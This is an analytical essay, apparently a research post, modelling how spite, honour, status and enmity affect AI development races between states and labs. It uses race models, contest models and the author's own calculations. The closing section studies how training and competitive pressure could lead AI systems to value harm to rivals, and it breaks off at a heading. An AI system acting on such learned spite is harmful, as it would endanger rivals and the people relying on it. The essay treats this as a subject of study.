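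In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If rank is all that matters, as this view implies, rivals have nothing to gain by cooperating, since only one state can be first. But the state in second place can still benefit from better medicines, and an AI disaster could harm both states.

Suppose the leading state gets 80 and the other gets 40, unless there is a disaster, which leaves both with nothing. State A has a 60 percent chance of leading, so without a disaster it expects 64 and state B expects 56. Sharing safety research would cut the chance of disaster from 30 to 10 percent without affecting who leads. A's expected payoff would rise from about 45 to 58, and B's from about 39 to 50.

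If B cares only about the gap, however, it prefers the more dangerous race, because it expects to trail A by 8 if there is no disaster, and a disaster would wipe out A's lead. But B has to care about almost nothing else to have this preference. Its utility without a disaster is 56 − 64σ, so it supports the safety research as long as σ is below 0.875, or k is below 7 in Grieco's formula (own calculation).

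Following Powell's argument, a more plausible reason for a state to resist cooperation is fear that its rival would use a lead in AI to dominate it. Sharing research that also makes AI more capable could help the rival do so sooner. This is a serious objection to some agreements, but its strength depends on what a state could do with its lead and whether anything could restrain it. Snidal's argument is less reassuring for AI than for trade, because the United States and China are well ahead of other states in advanced AI and compare themselves mainly with each other.

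### How honour and status lead to conflict

Dafoe and colleagues define status as an attribute, often a position in a hierarchy of deference. A state with high status expects those below it to give way. Conflict can start when the hierarchy is unclear, or when others treat a state as lower than it believes it is. Honour varies more between cultures, but it generally includes being willing to use force in response to wrongs, keeping commitments, and wanting to be seen as honourable.

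*Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe 2012) treats honour as a loss suffered by backing down once a leader's reputation is at stake. In the even fight described earlier, each risk-neutral side needs 0.40 and could accept 0.45 without dishonour. Suppose each side then publicly claims 0.60 and loses h in utility if it accepts less. Each now needs 0.40 + h. An h of 0.05 halves the settlement range, and an h above 0.10 eliminates it (own calculation).

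Secrecy can help in such cases. Dafoe and colleagues note that a humiliation usually does much less damage if the people who see it don't know that others saw it too. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey but insisted that the Soviets keep this part of the settlement secret. A spiteful leader would gain nothing from such secrecy, because the rival benefits from the concession whether or not anyone hears of it.

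### Southern presidents

The best quantitative evidence about honour comes from American presidents. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compares the third of them who grew up in the South, which has a well-studied culture of honour, with the rest. In experiments that Dafoe describes, insults upset Southerners more than other Americans and made them act more aggressively. Because the presidents all led the same country, lasting differences between countries don't confound the comparison.

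According to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*, Dafoe and Caughey studied 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes between the United States and one other country from 1816 to 2010. In each dispute, someone at least threatened force. They found that disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

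The dissertation contains an earlier version of this analysis, with 192 disputes up to 2001. Dafoe randomly reassigned the label "Southern" among the presidents to see how often chance would produce differences as large as the real ones. For force, duration and victory taken together, this happened about 3 percent of the time. Dafoe then varied the test, for example by matching Southern presidents with others who took office in similar conditions, or by changing which presidents counted as Southern. Across 96 combinations of these choices, the median was 6.7 percent, so at least half missed the conventional 5 percent threshold. Because there were only eleven Southern presidents, I think the result is good evidence of a difference but not a precise estimate of its size.

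Southern presidents and other presidents both got into about 1.6 disputes a year. They differed in what they did once a dispute had become militarised, as one would expect if honour makes backing down harder. A leader who hates to back down will fight more and hold out longer, and rivals will sometimes give way.

Dafoe considers other features of the South that might explain the pattern, including its racial hierarchy, farming interests and loyalty to the Democratic Party, but finds honour the only plausible mechanism. Any one president's actions are much harder to explain. A reviewer quoted in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-10* (2019) points out that research on leaders offers several explanations for Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam, including his Southern origin, his beliefs about foreign threats and his limited experience of combat.

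### Honour for its own sake and reputation that pays

Johnson may have been expressing pride when he said that America's honour was at stake in Southeast Asia. But he also gave a reason based on consequences, saying that a commitment dishonoured in South Vietnam would be dishonoured in forty other alliances.

A state can fight for its reputation without valuing honour. Suppose five rivals, one after another, each demand a different island from a state. Each island is worth 2 to the state, and fighting to keep one does 5 worth of damage to it. Fighting the first rival leaves the state 3 worse off than giving up the island, but saves islands worth 8 if it deters the other four. A state that doesn't value honour would therefore fight the first rival. If the fifth rival still challenged it, it would give up the island, because there would be nobody left to deter. A state that values honour, and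 so loses more than 3 in utility whenever it backs down, would fight the fifth rival too (own calculation).

Whether such fights deter anyone is less certain. According to Dafoe and colleagues, scholars agree that leaders care about reputation and status but disagree about whether observers judge states by their past behaviour. Three prominent studies of historical documents found little sign that observers do. Dafoe and colleagues warn against concluding that reputation is worthless, because officials rarely write down what their colleagues already know, and because states that expect to lose reputation by backing down may avoid backing down. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* adds that reputation matters most before a crisis, when a potential challenger has little other evidence. Once a crisis begins, the other side's diplomacy and military preparations provide better evidence.

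The study of Southern presidents can't separate the two motives, because Dafoe's model includes any reason for not backing down, whether the leader values honour, worries about what others will infer, or fears the reaction of voters at home. Another part of the dissertation, which compares leaders early in their time in office with the same leaders later on, is more informative about reputation valued for its benefits. New leaders have less established reputations and more time to benefit from them, and Dafoe found that their behaviour in disputes differed in the ways the theory predicts. A leader's upbringing doesn't change while in office, so a fixed attachment to honour can't explain this difference by itself.

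Dafoe and colleagues consider it largely futile to debate whether leaders value reputation for itself or for its benefits, because the two motives are so intertwined. Even a suicidal act of retaliation may follow from a commitment that was useful when the leader made it. They are right that behaviour in a single crisis rarely settles the question. But the distinction matters because it affects what would end the conflict. Leaders who value reputation only for its benefits should stop fighting for it when those benefits disappear. Dafoe's account of the US South suggests that concern for honour can be more persistent, since it survived there long after the conditions that produced it had faded.

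The evidence on status is weaker than the evidence on honour. Early studies of whether states fight when they have less status than they deserve had inconsistent results. More recent research reviewed by Dafoe and colleagues suggests that states with more status than they deserve may be less likely than "underachievers" to intervene in other states' conflicts. But these studies often measure status by the diplomats a state receives, which may be a poor guide to how others rank it. Lebow, whom Dafoe cites, attributes 73 of 94 wars mainly to standing or revenge. This total makes material interests look less important, but it combines concern for rank with vengefulness.

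The two can also be hard to separate in individuals. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that people respond to provocation, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation are the reasons.

### Do these preferences belong with spite?

Clifton counts risk-seeking as a conflict-prone preference because it makes an agent more willing to risk the losses of conflict. Honour and concern for rank also count, since each can make an agent reject settlements that a self-interested agent would accept. An agent can have any of these preferences without valuing harm to others.

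Of the three, concern for rank is the most similar to spite. A state that wants the largest possible lead can behave like a spiteful one, but it wants its rival to lose only because that widens the gap. A risk-seeker doesn't value the rival's loss, and would rather gamble for the whole prize in a lottery than fight a war that destroys part of it. Someone defending their honour may demand an apology or a fight, but can stop once the rival gives way.

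Honour can also make peace easier to keep. A rival that cares about honour may refuse a settlement that looks like a retreat, but once it has made a promise, it has a reason to keep it even when it would benefit from breaking it. If the main obstacle to peace is that neither side trusts the other's promises, some concern for honour on both sides could make a settlement more likely.

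## How enmity changes a race to build AI

In a race to build AI, each competitor decides how much safety to give up in order to come first. Armstrong and colleagues represent hostility between competitors as a single number, which they call enmity. In their model, disaster is more likely when the competitors are bitter enemies than when they are friends. But enmity also rises when competitors are greedy or afraid, so it is not a measure of spite.

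### Capability, safety and enmity

The model has n teams. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

Suppose one team has a capability of 0.4 and chooses a safety of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.1. Its rival has a capability of 0.3 and chooses a safety of 0.1, which gives it a score of 0.2. The rival wins despite being less capable, and its AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

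Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A larger µ makes skill matter more relative to recklessness. If µ is 0.5, skill can put one team at most half a point ahead of another, but dropping all precautions gains a team a full point.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

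### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. We can find s by working out what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is ε × se/µ.
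- If it was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss. This means that se/µ = 1/n, and so

s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

With two teams, a µ of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the safety level s is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Halving the enmity doubles s to 0.5 and cuts the risk to 50 percent. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk would be 90 percent.

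The teams would all prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a safety of 0.25 expect 0.125 each, and they would expect 0.5 each if both took full precautions (own calculation). But neither team can reach that payoff alone, because a team that takes more care is more likely to lose.

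### Why it matters what the teams know

Now let each team know its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. More capable teams take more care, because they can do so and still win. With two teams, lowering safety by ε brings an expected gain of ε × se/((1 − s′)µ), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The expected loss is ε × x/µ, because x/µ is the team's chance of winning. These are equal when s = x/(1 + e). For n teams, the result is

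s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone's capabilities are public, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. To overtake the leader, the second team has to choose a safety of just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then get about s − Δ from winning, compared with s(1 − e) from losing. These are equal when

s = Δ/e

so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If Δ is larger than e, the leader takes full precautions.

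The next table gives the risk of disaster for two teams and a µ of 0.5 (own calculation from the model's formulas).

| Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

The race is safest when no team knows whether it is weak. Each team then thinks it has a fair chance of winning, so it has something to lose by being reckless.

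As enmity falls, the risk falls a lot under public information but hardly at all under private information, because weak teams still drop their precautions. A team that privately knows it has almost no capability will almost certainly lose. Its precautions matter only if it wins, so it gives up almost nothing by dropping them, and its score is then close to 0. A more capable team needs a positive score to beat it, so its own safety must stay below its capability, however small the enmity is. With a µ of 0.5, the winner's capability averages 1/3, so the risk stays above 67 percent as long as there is any enmity.

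When capabilities are public, a weak team can see how much safety it would have to give up to win. If its enmity is low, it would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a dangerous AI. The leader knows this, so it can be careful without losing the race.

Public information can be riskier than private information, even at moderate enmity. If skill matters a lot, a capable team feels safe enough to take precautions when it can't see its rivals, but not when it can see that one is close. With a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 33 percent under private information and 42 percent under public information (own calculation).

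Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Their results suggest that secrecy can make some races safer, but they note that it also makes trust harder to build.

### What enmity measures

Enmity compares two differences:

e = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster)

where each term is the utility of that outcome. Anything that changes one of the three utilities changes e, whether or not it has to do with hostility.

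The table below shows how different motives affect e in a race between two teams. The winner of a successful race always gets 100. The last column gives the risk of disaster when neither team knows its own capability or the other's and µ is 0.5 (own calculation).

| Situation | Loser gets | Each gets in a disaster | σ | e | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner shares the benefits | 50 | −100 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
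| The loser gets nothing | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The winner oppresses the loser | −50 | −100 | 0 | 0.75 | 67% |
| The winner destroys the loser | −100 | −100 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| The loser gets nothing, and both teams are spiteful | 0 | −100 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| The loser gets nothing, and a disaster is far worse | 0 | −900 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |

Two teams that each expect the other to destroy them take the same safety precautions as two moderately spiteful teams with nothing to fear, so an observer couldn't tell the two races apart by their safety levels alone.

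Spite raises e by making a rival's victory more painful and a shared disaster less painful, since the rival suffers too. But in this example, e depends more on how bad the teams think a disaster would be than on how they feel about each other. If both teams think it would be nine times as bad, e falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though they like each other no better. Two labs may therefore behave differently because they disagree about how bad a disaster would be.

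Later researchers also recognise that the enmity parameter, e, covers more than hostility. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write that enmity can be high because two states are already rivals or because the technology would give the winner a very large advantage. They expect that even bitter rivals would take few risks to build a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a side that loses to a safe winner gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W has the same role as e, but its name doesn't suggest hostility.

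### When a disaster is better than losing

If e is above 1, a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but exclude it. A self-interested team could have this preference if it expected its rival to harm it more than the disaster would, but a spiteful team could have it even if losing would do it no harm. In the table, e exceeds 1 when the loser gets nothing and σ is above 0.5.

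The race is only somewhat more reckless when the formulas are extended to this case. With two teams, a µ of 0.5 and an e of 2, the risk is 88 percent when nobody knows any capabilities and 89 percent when each team knows only its own. If capabilities are public, the risk stays at 83 percent, because the leader already takes so few precautions that the second team couldn't win even by taking none, and greater enmity therefore doesn't lead the second team to cut any further (own calculation).

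More importantly, enmity changes how a losing team regards the winner's precautions. Suppose the leader's safety is 0.5, and a team that is sure to lose has a discovery that would raise it to 0.8. Sharing the discovery would change the losing team's utility by 0.3 × (1 − e). If e is 0.5, the team gains 0.15, so it should share the discovery. If e is 1, it doesn't care. If e is 1.5, it loses 0.15, so it would keep the discovery secret and might spend resources to prevent the leader from finding it.

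### Spending more to win

Teams can also compete by spending money. Economists often model this as a Tullock contest, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If two competitors spend x and y on a prize worth V, the first wins with probability x/(x + y) and does not get x back even if it wins.

With a spite coefficient of σ, winning is worth V(1 + σ) more than losing, because it gains the prize and also denies it to the rival. A competitor keeps spending until another dollar raises the expected value of winning by exactly a dollar, which happens when

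V(1 + σ) × y/(x + y)² = 1

If both have the same σ, each spends V(1 + σ)/4. The table shows the results for a prize of 100 (own calculation).

| σ of each | Each spends | Each expects to be left with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

When both competitors have a σ of 1, they together spend as much as the prize is worth. If only one is spiteful, with a σ of 0.5, it spends 36 and its self-interested rival spends 24. The spiteful competitor's expected payoff falls from 25 to 24, and its rival's falls from 25 to 16.

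Two players can together spend the full value of the prize without either feeling spite. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2004) reach this same result with the kind of evolutionary competition that Konrad and Morath use in their model of war.

Sheremeta (2013), a review of laboratory contests, finds that participants usually spend more than self-interested players would. Spite is one possible explanation, but another is that people enjoy winning. If winning a prize of 100 brings a further 50 in enjoyment, a player without spite spends (100 + 50)/4 = 37.5, the same as a player with a σ of 0.5.

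Setting the prize to zero would help separate these explanations. Someone who enjoys winning would still spend money to win, but a spiteful person who cares only about the money each player ends up with would not, because the rival has no prize to lose.

### Sabotage

A competitor that can't win by racing may try to stop the leader instead. Suppose the leader's safety is 0.8, and a team that is about to lose could disable the leader's project and win with a safety of 0.5. Sabotage would give that team an expected payoff of 0.5, while losing would give it 0.8 × (1 − e), where e is its enmity. Even if sabotage has no other downside, the team should choose it only if e is above 0.375 (own calculation). At lower enmity, the team prefers to lose because the leader's AI is more likely to be safe.

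Sabotaging the leader's progress is therefore weak evidence of malice. Sabotaging only its safety work would be much stronger evidence of extreme enmity. It makes a disaster more likely without helping the saboteur win, so in this model only a team with an e above 1 would want to do it.

A state can also threaten sabotage to prevent a race. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China, in which each side threatens to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres if the other stops cooperating. This would be instrumental punishment, and it works only if a state that complies is safe from attack.

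Spite weakens the threat of sabotage because a spiteful rival may attack a state even if it complies with an agreement to pause. Suppose a state gains 10 from racing and loses 30 if it is sabotaged. If its rival will sabotage it for racing but not for complying, the state should comply. But if it thinks the rival will attack a compliant state with probability q, it expects to lose 30q by complying and 30 − 10 = 20 by racing. It should then race if q is above two thirds (own calculation).

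### Adding luck

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so the chance of winning depends on the size of a competitor's lead and on how decisive the race is. If a state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is about 52 percent at a decisiveness of 1, 62 percent at 5, and 99 percent at 50 (own calculation from their formula).

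States are more careful when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because giving up safety then raises their chance of winning by less. Luck also changes the effect of information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness, which is lower when luck matters more, is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and to rise later.

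In the model, more enmity never increases safety, but its effect depends on the kind of race. The model also covers races in which either side's tests can cause a disaster, not only the winner's. If the race is highly decisive, or if both sides' precautions matter about equally, the risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still low. Slightly improving relations between states that remain enemies would then do little good, and making the race less decisive might help more.

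### The frustrated laggard

Real competitors can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. If the race ends successfully, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e.

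A simplified example shows when a state that is behind will gamble (own calculation). Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, and the state is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of losing. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.5e, so the state deploys if e is above 0.2. A weaker state with the same risk of disaster but only a 5 percent chance of winning deploys only if e is above about 0.67.

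A hostile state is most dangerous when it is behind but still has a realistic chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that if such a state catches up, the risk can fall, because it can compete using technology it understands better. With less enmity, or if the state that is behind is less capable, the race instead becomes more dangerous when it is close.

This differs from the 2013 model, where a smaller gap between teams always means less safety when capabilities are public. Teams in that model can't learn, so they can only close a gap by cutting precautions.

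Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In the simplified example, suppose the laggard's deploying carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and a 30 percent chance of winning. The laggard deploys only if e is above 0.4. Research that lowers the risk to 10 percent and raises the chance of winning to 40 percent lowers this threshold to 0.2. A laggard with an e of 0.3 would have waited without the research but now deploys, so the risk from its deploying rises from 0 to 10 percent. A laggard with an e of 0.6 would have deployed anyway, so the research cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent.

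Safety research is thus more likely to help when enmity is high. But a state is probably least willing to share this research with the rivals whose recklessness sharing it could most reliably reduce.

### When harm from a rival helps cooperation

Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. The enmity parameter, e, partly measures the harm that a rival's progress does to a competitor's own interests, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a reason for doubt about that part.

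In that model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both firms race at the same speed, their profits grow only at rate α − β. When β is high, each firm's progress mostly takes business from the other, so both would lose little profit by slowing down together.

Suppose the firms face a constant rate of disaster whenever they are ahead of the safety threshold, the threshold advances at half their top speed, and α is 2. The firms can then sustain a slow, safe pace if the rate of disaster is at least 0.5 × (2 − β). This minimum is 0.5 when β is 1 and 0.25 when β is 1.5 (own calculation), so restraint is easier to sustain when a rival's progress does more harm. However, racing is also an equilibrium in both cases unless the rate is above 1.

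Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, the firms here can respond to each other. A firm that speeds up expects its rival to speed up too, so it can't count on keeping a lead. Fudenberg and Koh show that this deterrent to speeding up weakens if firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

The parameter β does not represent spite, because each firm still cares only about its own profit. A firm that also valued its rival's losses would have an extra reason to take the lead. The result is a reason not to treat all the components of e alike, since what a competitor stands to lose may affect a race differently from how it feels about its rival.

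### Races without hostility

Other recent models also explain racing, and sometimes restraint, without hostility. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each country chooses between a moratorium, which is perfectly safe, and racing, which the paper assumes is 85 percent safe. Suppose the two countries are evenly matched and a country racing alone always wins. If both pause, each expects 1 − W/2. A country that breaks the pause expects 0.85, so it gains only if W is above 0.3 (own calculation). If W is below 0.3, two self-interested countries can sustain a moratorium, as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

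*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases both the total speed and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, likewise trace premature deployment to the advantage of moving first. They also find that firms sometimes wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rival's experiments instead of taking the risk itself.

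### What race experiments can't separate

Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure spite in their AI race experiment, so their results can't distinguish retaliation from an attempt to keep up. They also cite earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win, a response that doesn't require resentment.

They then built a model in which strategies spread according to their earnings. One strategy starts with unsafe development and then responds to the rival's last choice. It did best when the maximum risk was intermediate and selection for higher earnings was strong. Always choosing unsafe development did best at the lowest risk, and starting safely and then responding to the rival did best at the highest. Payoffs alone can therefore favour behaviour that looks aggressive or retaliatory.

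The experiment also differs from the enmity models in who suffers from a disaster. According to *Humans Are More Diverse*, a setback wipes out the earnings of the company that took the risks, but not its rival's. Participants never had to decide whether to risk harming both sides to stop a rival from winning, so we can't infer from their choices how they compare those outcomes.

An experimenter could measure how enmity affects risk-taking more directly by varying what the loser receives and having any disaster hurt both players. If participants take the same risks against a computer as against a person, spite is unlikely to be the reason. If they take more risk against a person who has previously cheated them, with the same prize and odds, vengefulness becomes a plausible explanation.

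### Rivals who call for restraint

The leading AI companies compete hard, but their heads have publicly agreed that slowing down would be valuable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

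These rivals may still bear each other ill will. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down out of self-interest alone, and a moderately spiteful firm could do so too if it expected to suffer badly in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect a different motive and warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already ahead. A spiteful leading firm might welcome that protection even more than a greedy one would.

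An executive can also endorse a slowdown without giving anything up if they expect rivals to refuse or expect no government to enforce a pause. Stopping when a company was close to overtaking a rival would reveal more about its motives, though it might have stopped because it feared a disaster or had run into technical trouble.

The same caution applies to states. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, according to a September 2026 Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Each can benefit from talks that lower the other's risk of a disaster as long as its own e is below 1, so even a very hostile government could have reason to take part. A government might also join to learn how far its rival has got.

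Even if the countries hold talks, they may find it hard to cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if both countries place enormous value on being first, the race will make it much harder for them to work together on essential safety research. In the 2013 model's terms, a very large prize raises the enmity parameter e even if neither government becomes more spiteful, and a higher e reduces what each gains from making the other's AI safer.

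Harmful acts are no easier to interpret. According to Stafford and colleagues, the United States tightened its restrictions on semiconductor exports to China in 2022, with the stated aim of keeping the chips out of new Chinese weapons. Like a spiteful act, the restrictions harm a rival at some cost to American sellers. But a state that only feared those weapons or wanted a commercial lead would accept the same cost. Even a state that cared mainly about safety might want a wider gap in capability. In the 2013 model, with public capabilities and an e of 0.5, widening the gap Δ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a wider gap could instead make a hostile laggard more reckless.

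The Manhattan Project shows that risk-taking can outlast the rivalry that first justified it. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the project's risk-taking partly to fear that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. They also cite the observation of Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, that unnecessary risks continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a German bomb can't explain those later risks, but momentum, the wish to finish, or concern about another rival might.

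A better test of motive would be whether a lab shares a safety discovery that it could give away for free and that would not speed up its rivals. A self-interested lab would share it if it expected to suffer from a rival's disaster, while a sufficiently spiteful lab would withhold it. But a well-meaning lab might also withhold it if it feared that a rival would respond by deploying a more dangerous system. To tell the spiteful lab from the well-meaning one, an observer would need to know what the lab expected its rival to do with the discovery.

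## How training and competition could produce spiteful AI systems

Developers who bear their rivals no ill will could still build spiteful AI systems. A developer trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, and the system may come to value something that merely tended to bring the reward. Macé and colleagues describe four ways a system could come to value harm to others. Spite may earn reward because it makes rivals give way, or because harming others directly raises the system's own score. The system may also learn spite from people, or generalise badly from training in which it did nothing harmful.

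### Spite that makes rivals give way

Economists study the first of these with the indirect evolutionary approach. In their models, agents act on their preferences, but selection depends on material payoffs. A preference spreads if agents who have it get higher material payoffs than others, even if they aren't trying to. For an AI system, training reward would take the place of the material payoff. Spite that spreads because it is useful can still be intrinsic, since the agents who have it value harming others for its own sake.

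Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A selfish firm earns most by producing 6 minus half its rival's output, so two selfish firms each produce 4, sell at a price of 4 and earn 16. A firm with a spite coefficient of σ produces 6 minus (1 − σ)/2 times its rival's output. It produces more than a selfish firm would because a lower price also hurts the rival. The table shows what happens when firm A, firm B or both have a σ of 0.5 (own calculation).

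| Firms | A's output | B's output | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| A spiteful, and B knows it | 5.14 | 3.43 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| A spiteful, but B thinks A is selfish | 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Both spiteful, and both know it | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

If firm B knows that firm A is spiteful, it expects A to flood the market, so it cuts its own output to support the price. A then earns more than a selfish firm would. But when both firms are spiteful, neither cuts back enough and both lose money. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, mutual spite usually has this effect, and in a stable equilibrium greater altruism can raise the players' joint payoff but cannot lower it.

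A σ of 0.5 is too high to be stable in this market, because a selfish firm earns slightly more against a spiteful rival (11.8) than a second spiteful firm does (11.5). The stable value is 1/3. If both firms have this σ and both know it, each earns 13.5 and neither could earn more with any other σ. The stable value comes from a formula that DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, take from earlier work by Possajennikov. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spite is stable across a large range of similar games.

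Competition can also favour goodwill. Suppose the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, and each firm's sales are 12 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If one firm raises its price, the other has a reason to raise its price too. Two selfish firms charge 8 and earn 64 each. The stable σ is −1/3, so each firm values its rival's profit. Two such firms charge 9 and earn 67.5 each (own calculation).

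The two markets differ in how a firm responds to its rival. Outputs are strategic substitutes here, because the more one firm produces, the less the other gains by producing more. Prices are strategic complements, because a higher price from one firm makes a higher price more profitable for the other. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, had found that this difference determines whether evolution favours altruism or self-interest. Chicken resembles the output game, since daring is less attractive to a driver when the other dares. Macé and colleagues therefore expect that training on many games like Chicken could favour spite.

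The number of competitors also matters. *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game* (Cheikbossian and Peña, 2026) models people who contribute to a shared project, and finds the same dependence on whether their efforts are substitutes or complements. For one set of parameter values, selection pushes σ towards 0.09 in pairs but only 0.02 in groups of ten (own calculation). In the model, a uniform population can also split into types with different social preferences if one person's effort can easily replace another's. If something similar happened in training, a population of AI systems could include some spiteful ones even if the average system was not spiteful.

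### What rivals can see

Rivals don't give way to spite they can't detect. In the table, hidden spite reduces A's earnings from 16 to 15. Possajennikov finds that only selfish preferences are stable when players don't know each other's preferences. Macé and colleagues cite a more general analysis by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) for the same point.

But rivals may not need to detect spite very often. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) distinguishes a preference's direct effect on what its owner does from its indirect effect on what others do. A slight bias has a negligible direct effect because it moves its owner only slightly away from the most profitable action, but its indirect effect can be much larger.

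In the output game, a σ of 0.1 lowers A's payoff by only 0.04 when B doesn't notice it, and raises it by 0.48 when B does. Spite this mild therefore raises A's average payoff if B detects it more than about 8 percent of the time and otherwise assumes that A is selfish. A σ of 0.5 does so only if B detects it more than 38 percent of the time (own calculation).

A does best when it is selfish but B believes it is spiteful. If B mistakenly thinks that A's σ is 0.5, a selfish A can earn 18.4, compared with 17.6 for a firm that really is spiteful (own calculation). B therefore has reason to doubt any show of spite that A could easily fake.

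B could also ignore what it knows about A. If B always produces 4, A's spite lowers A's earnings even when B can see that A is spiteful. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that earlier models exclude such rivals by assuming that everyone responds to everyone else's preferences. When DiGiovanni and colleagues allow fixed actions, spite is no longer the only stable outcome in games like this one. If working out a response also carries a larger penalty than following a fixed rule, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the selfish equilibrium regardless of the opponent.

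Spite can become stable again when agents play several games, because having a separate rule for each game also has a disadvantage. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated this with two games and populations of ten. When one game strongly favoured spite and the other weakly favoured altruism, agents became spiteful even if the first game made up a small share of play. Once that share exceeded about a tenth, increasing it further hardly changed how spiteful they became. Games that strongly favoured altruism had a similar influence towards altruism.

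A developer therefore couldn't assume that a small amount of harsh competition in training is harmless. But the simulated agents had to use the same value of σ in both games. A neural network may be able to learn when each attitude is advantageous, which would make it less likely to carry hostility from one game into another.

Another objection is that a cooperative newcomer could displace a spiteful population. Suppose every firm has a σ of 1/3, produces 4.5 and earns 13.5. A newcomer could produce 4.5 against these firms but only 3 against its own kind. It would earn 13.5 against the spiteful firms and 18 against its own kind, so its type would spread (own calculation). DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the newcomer needs a more complex strategy to recognise its own kind and act differently towards them, and that the disadvantage of this complexity can keep such newcomers out.

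### Selection by rank

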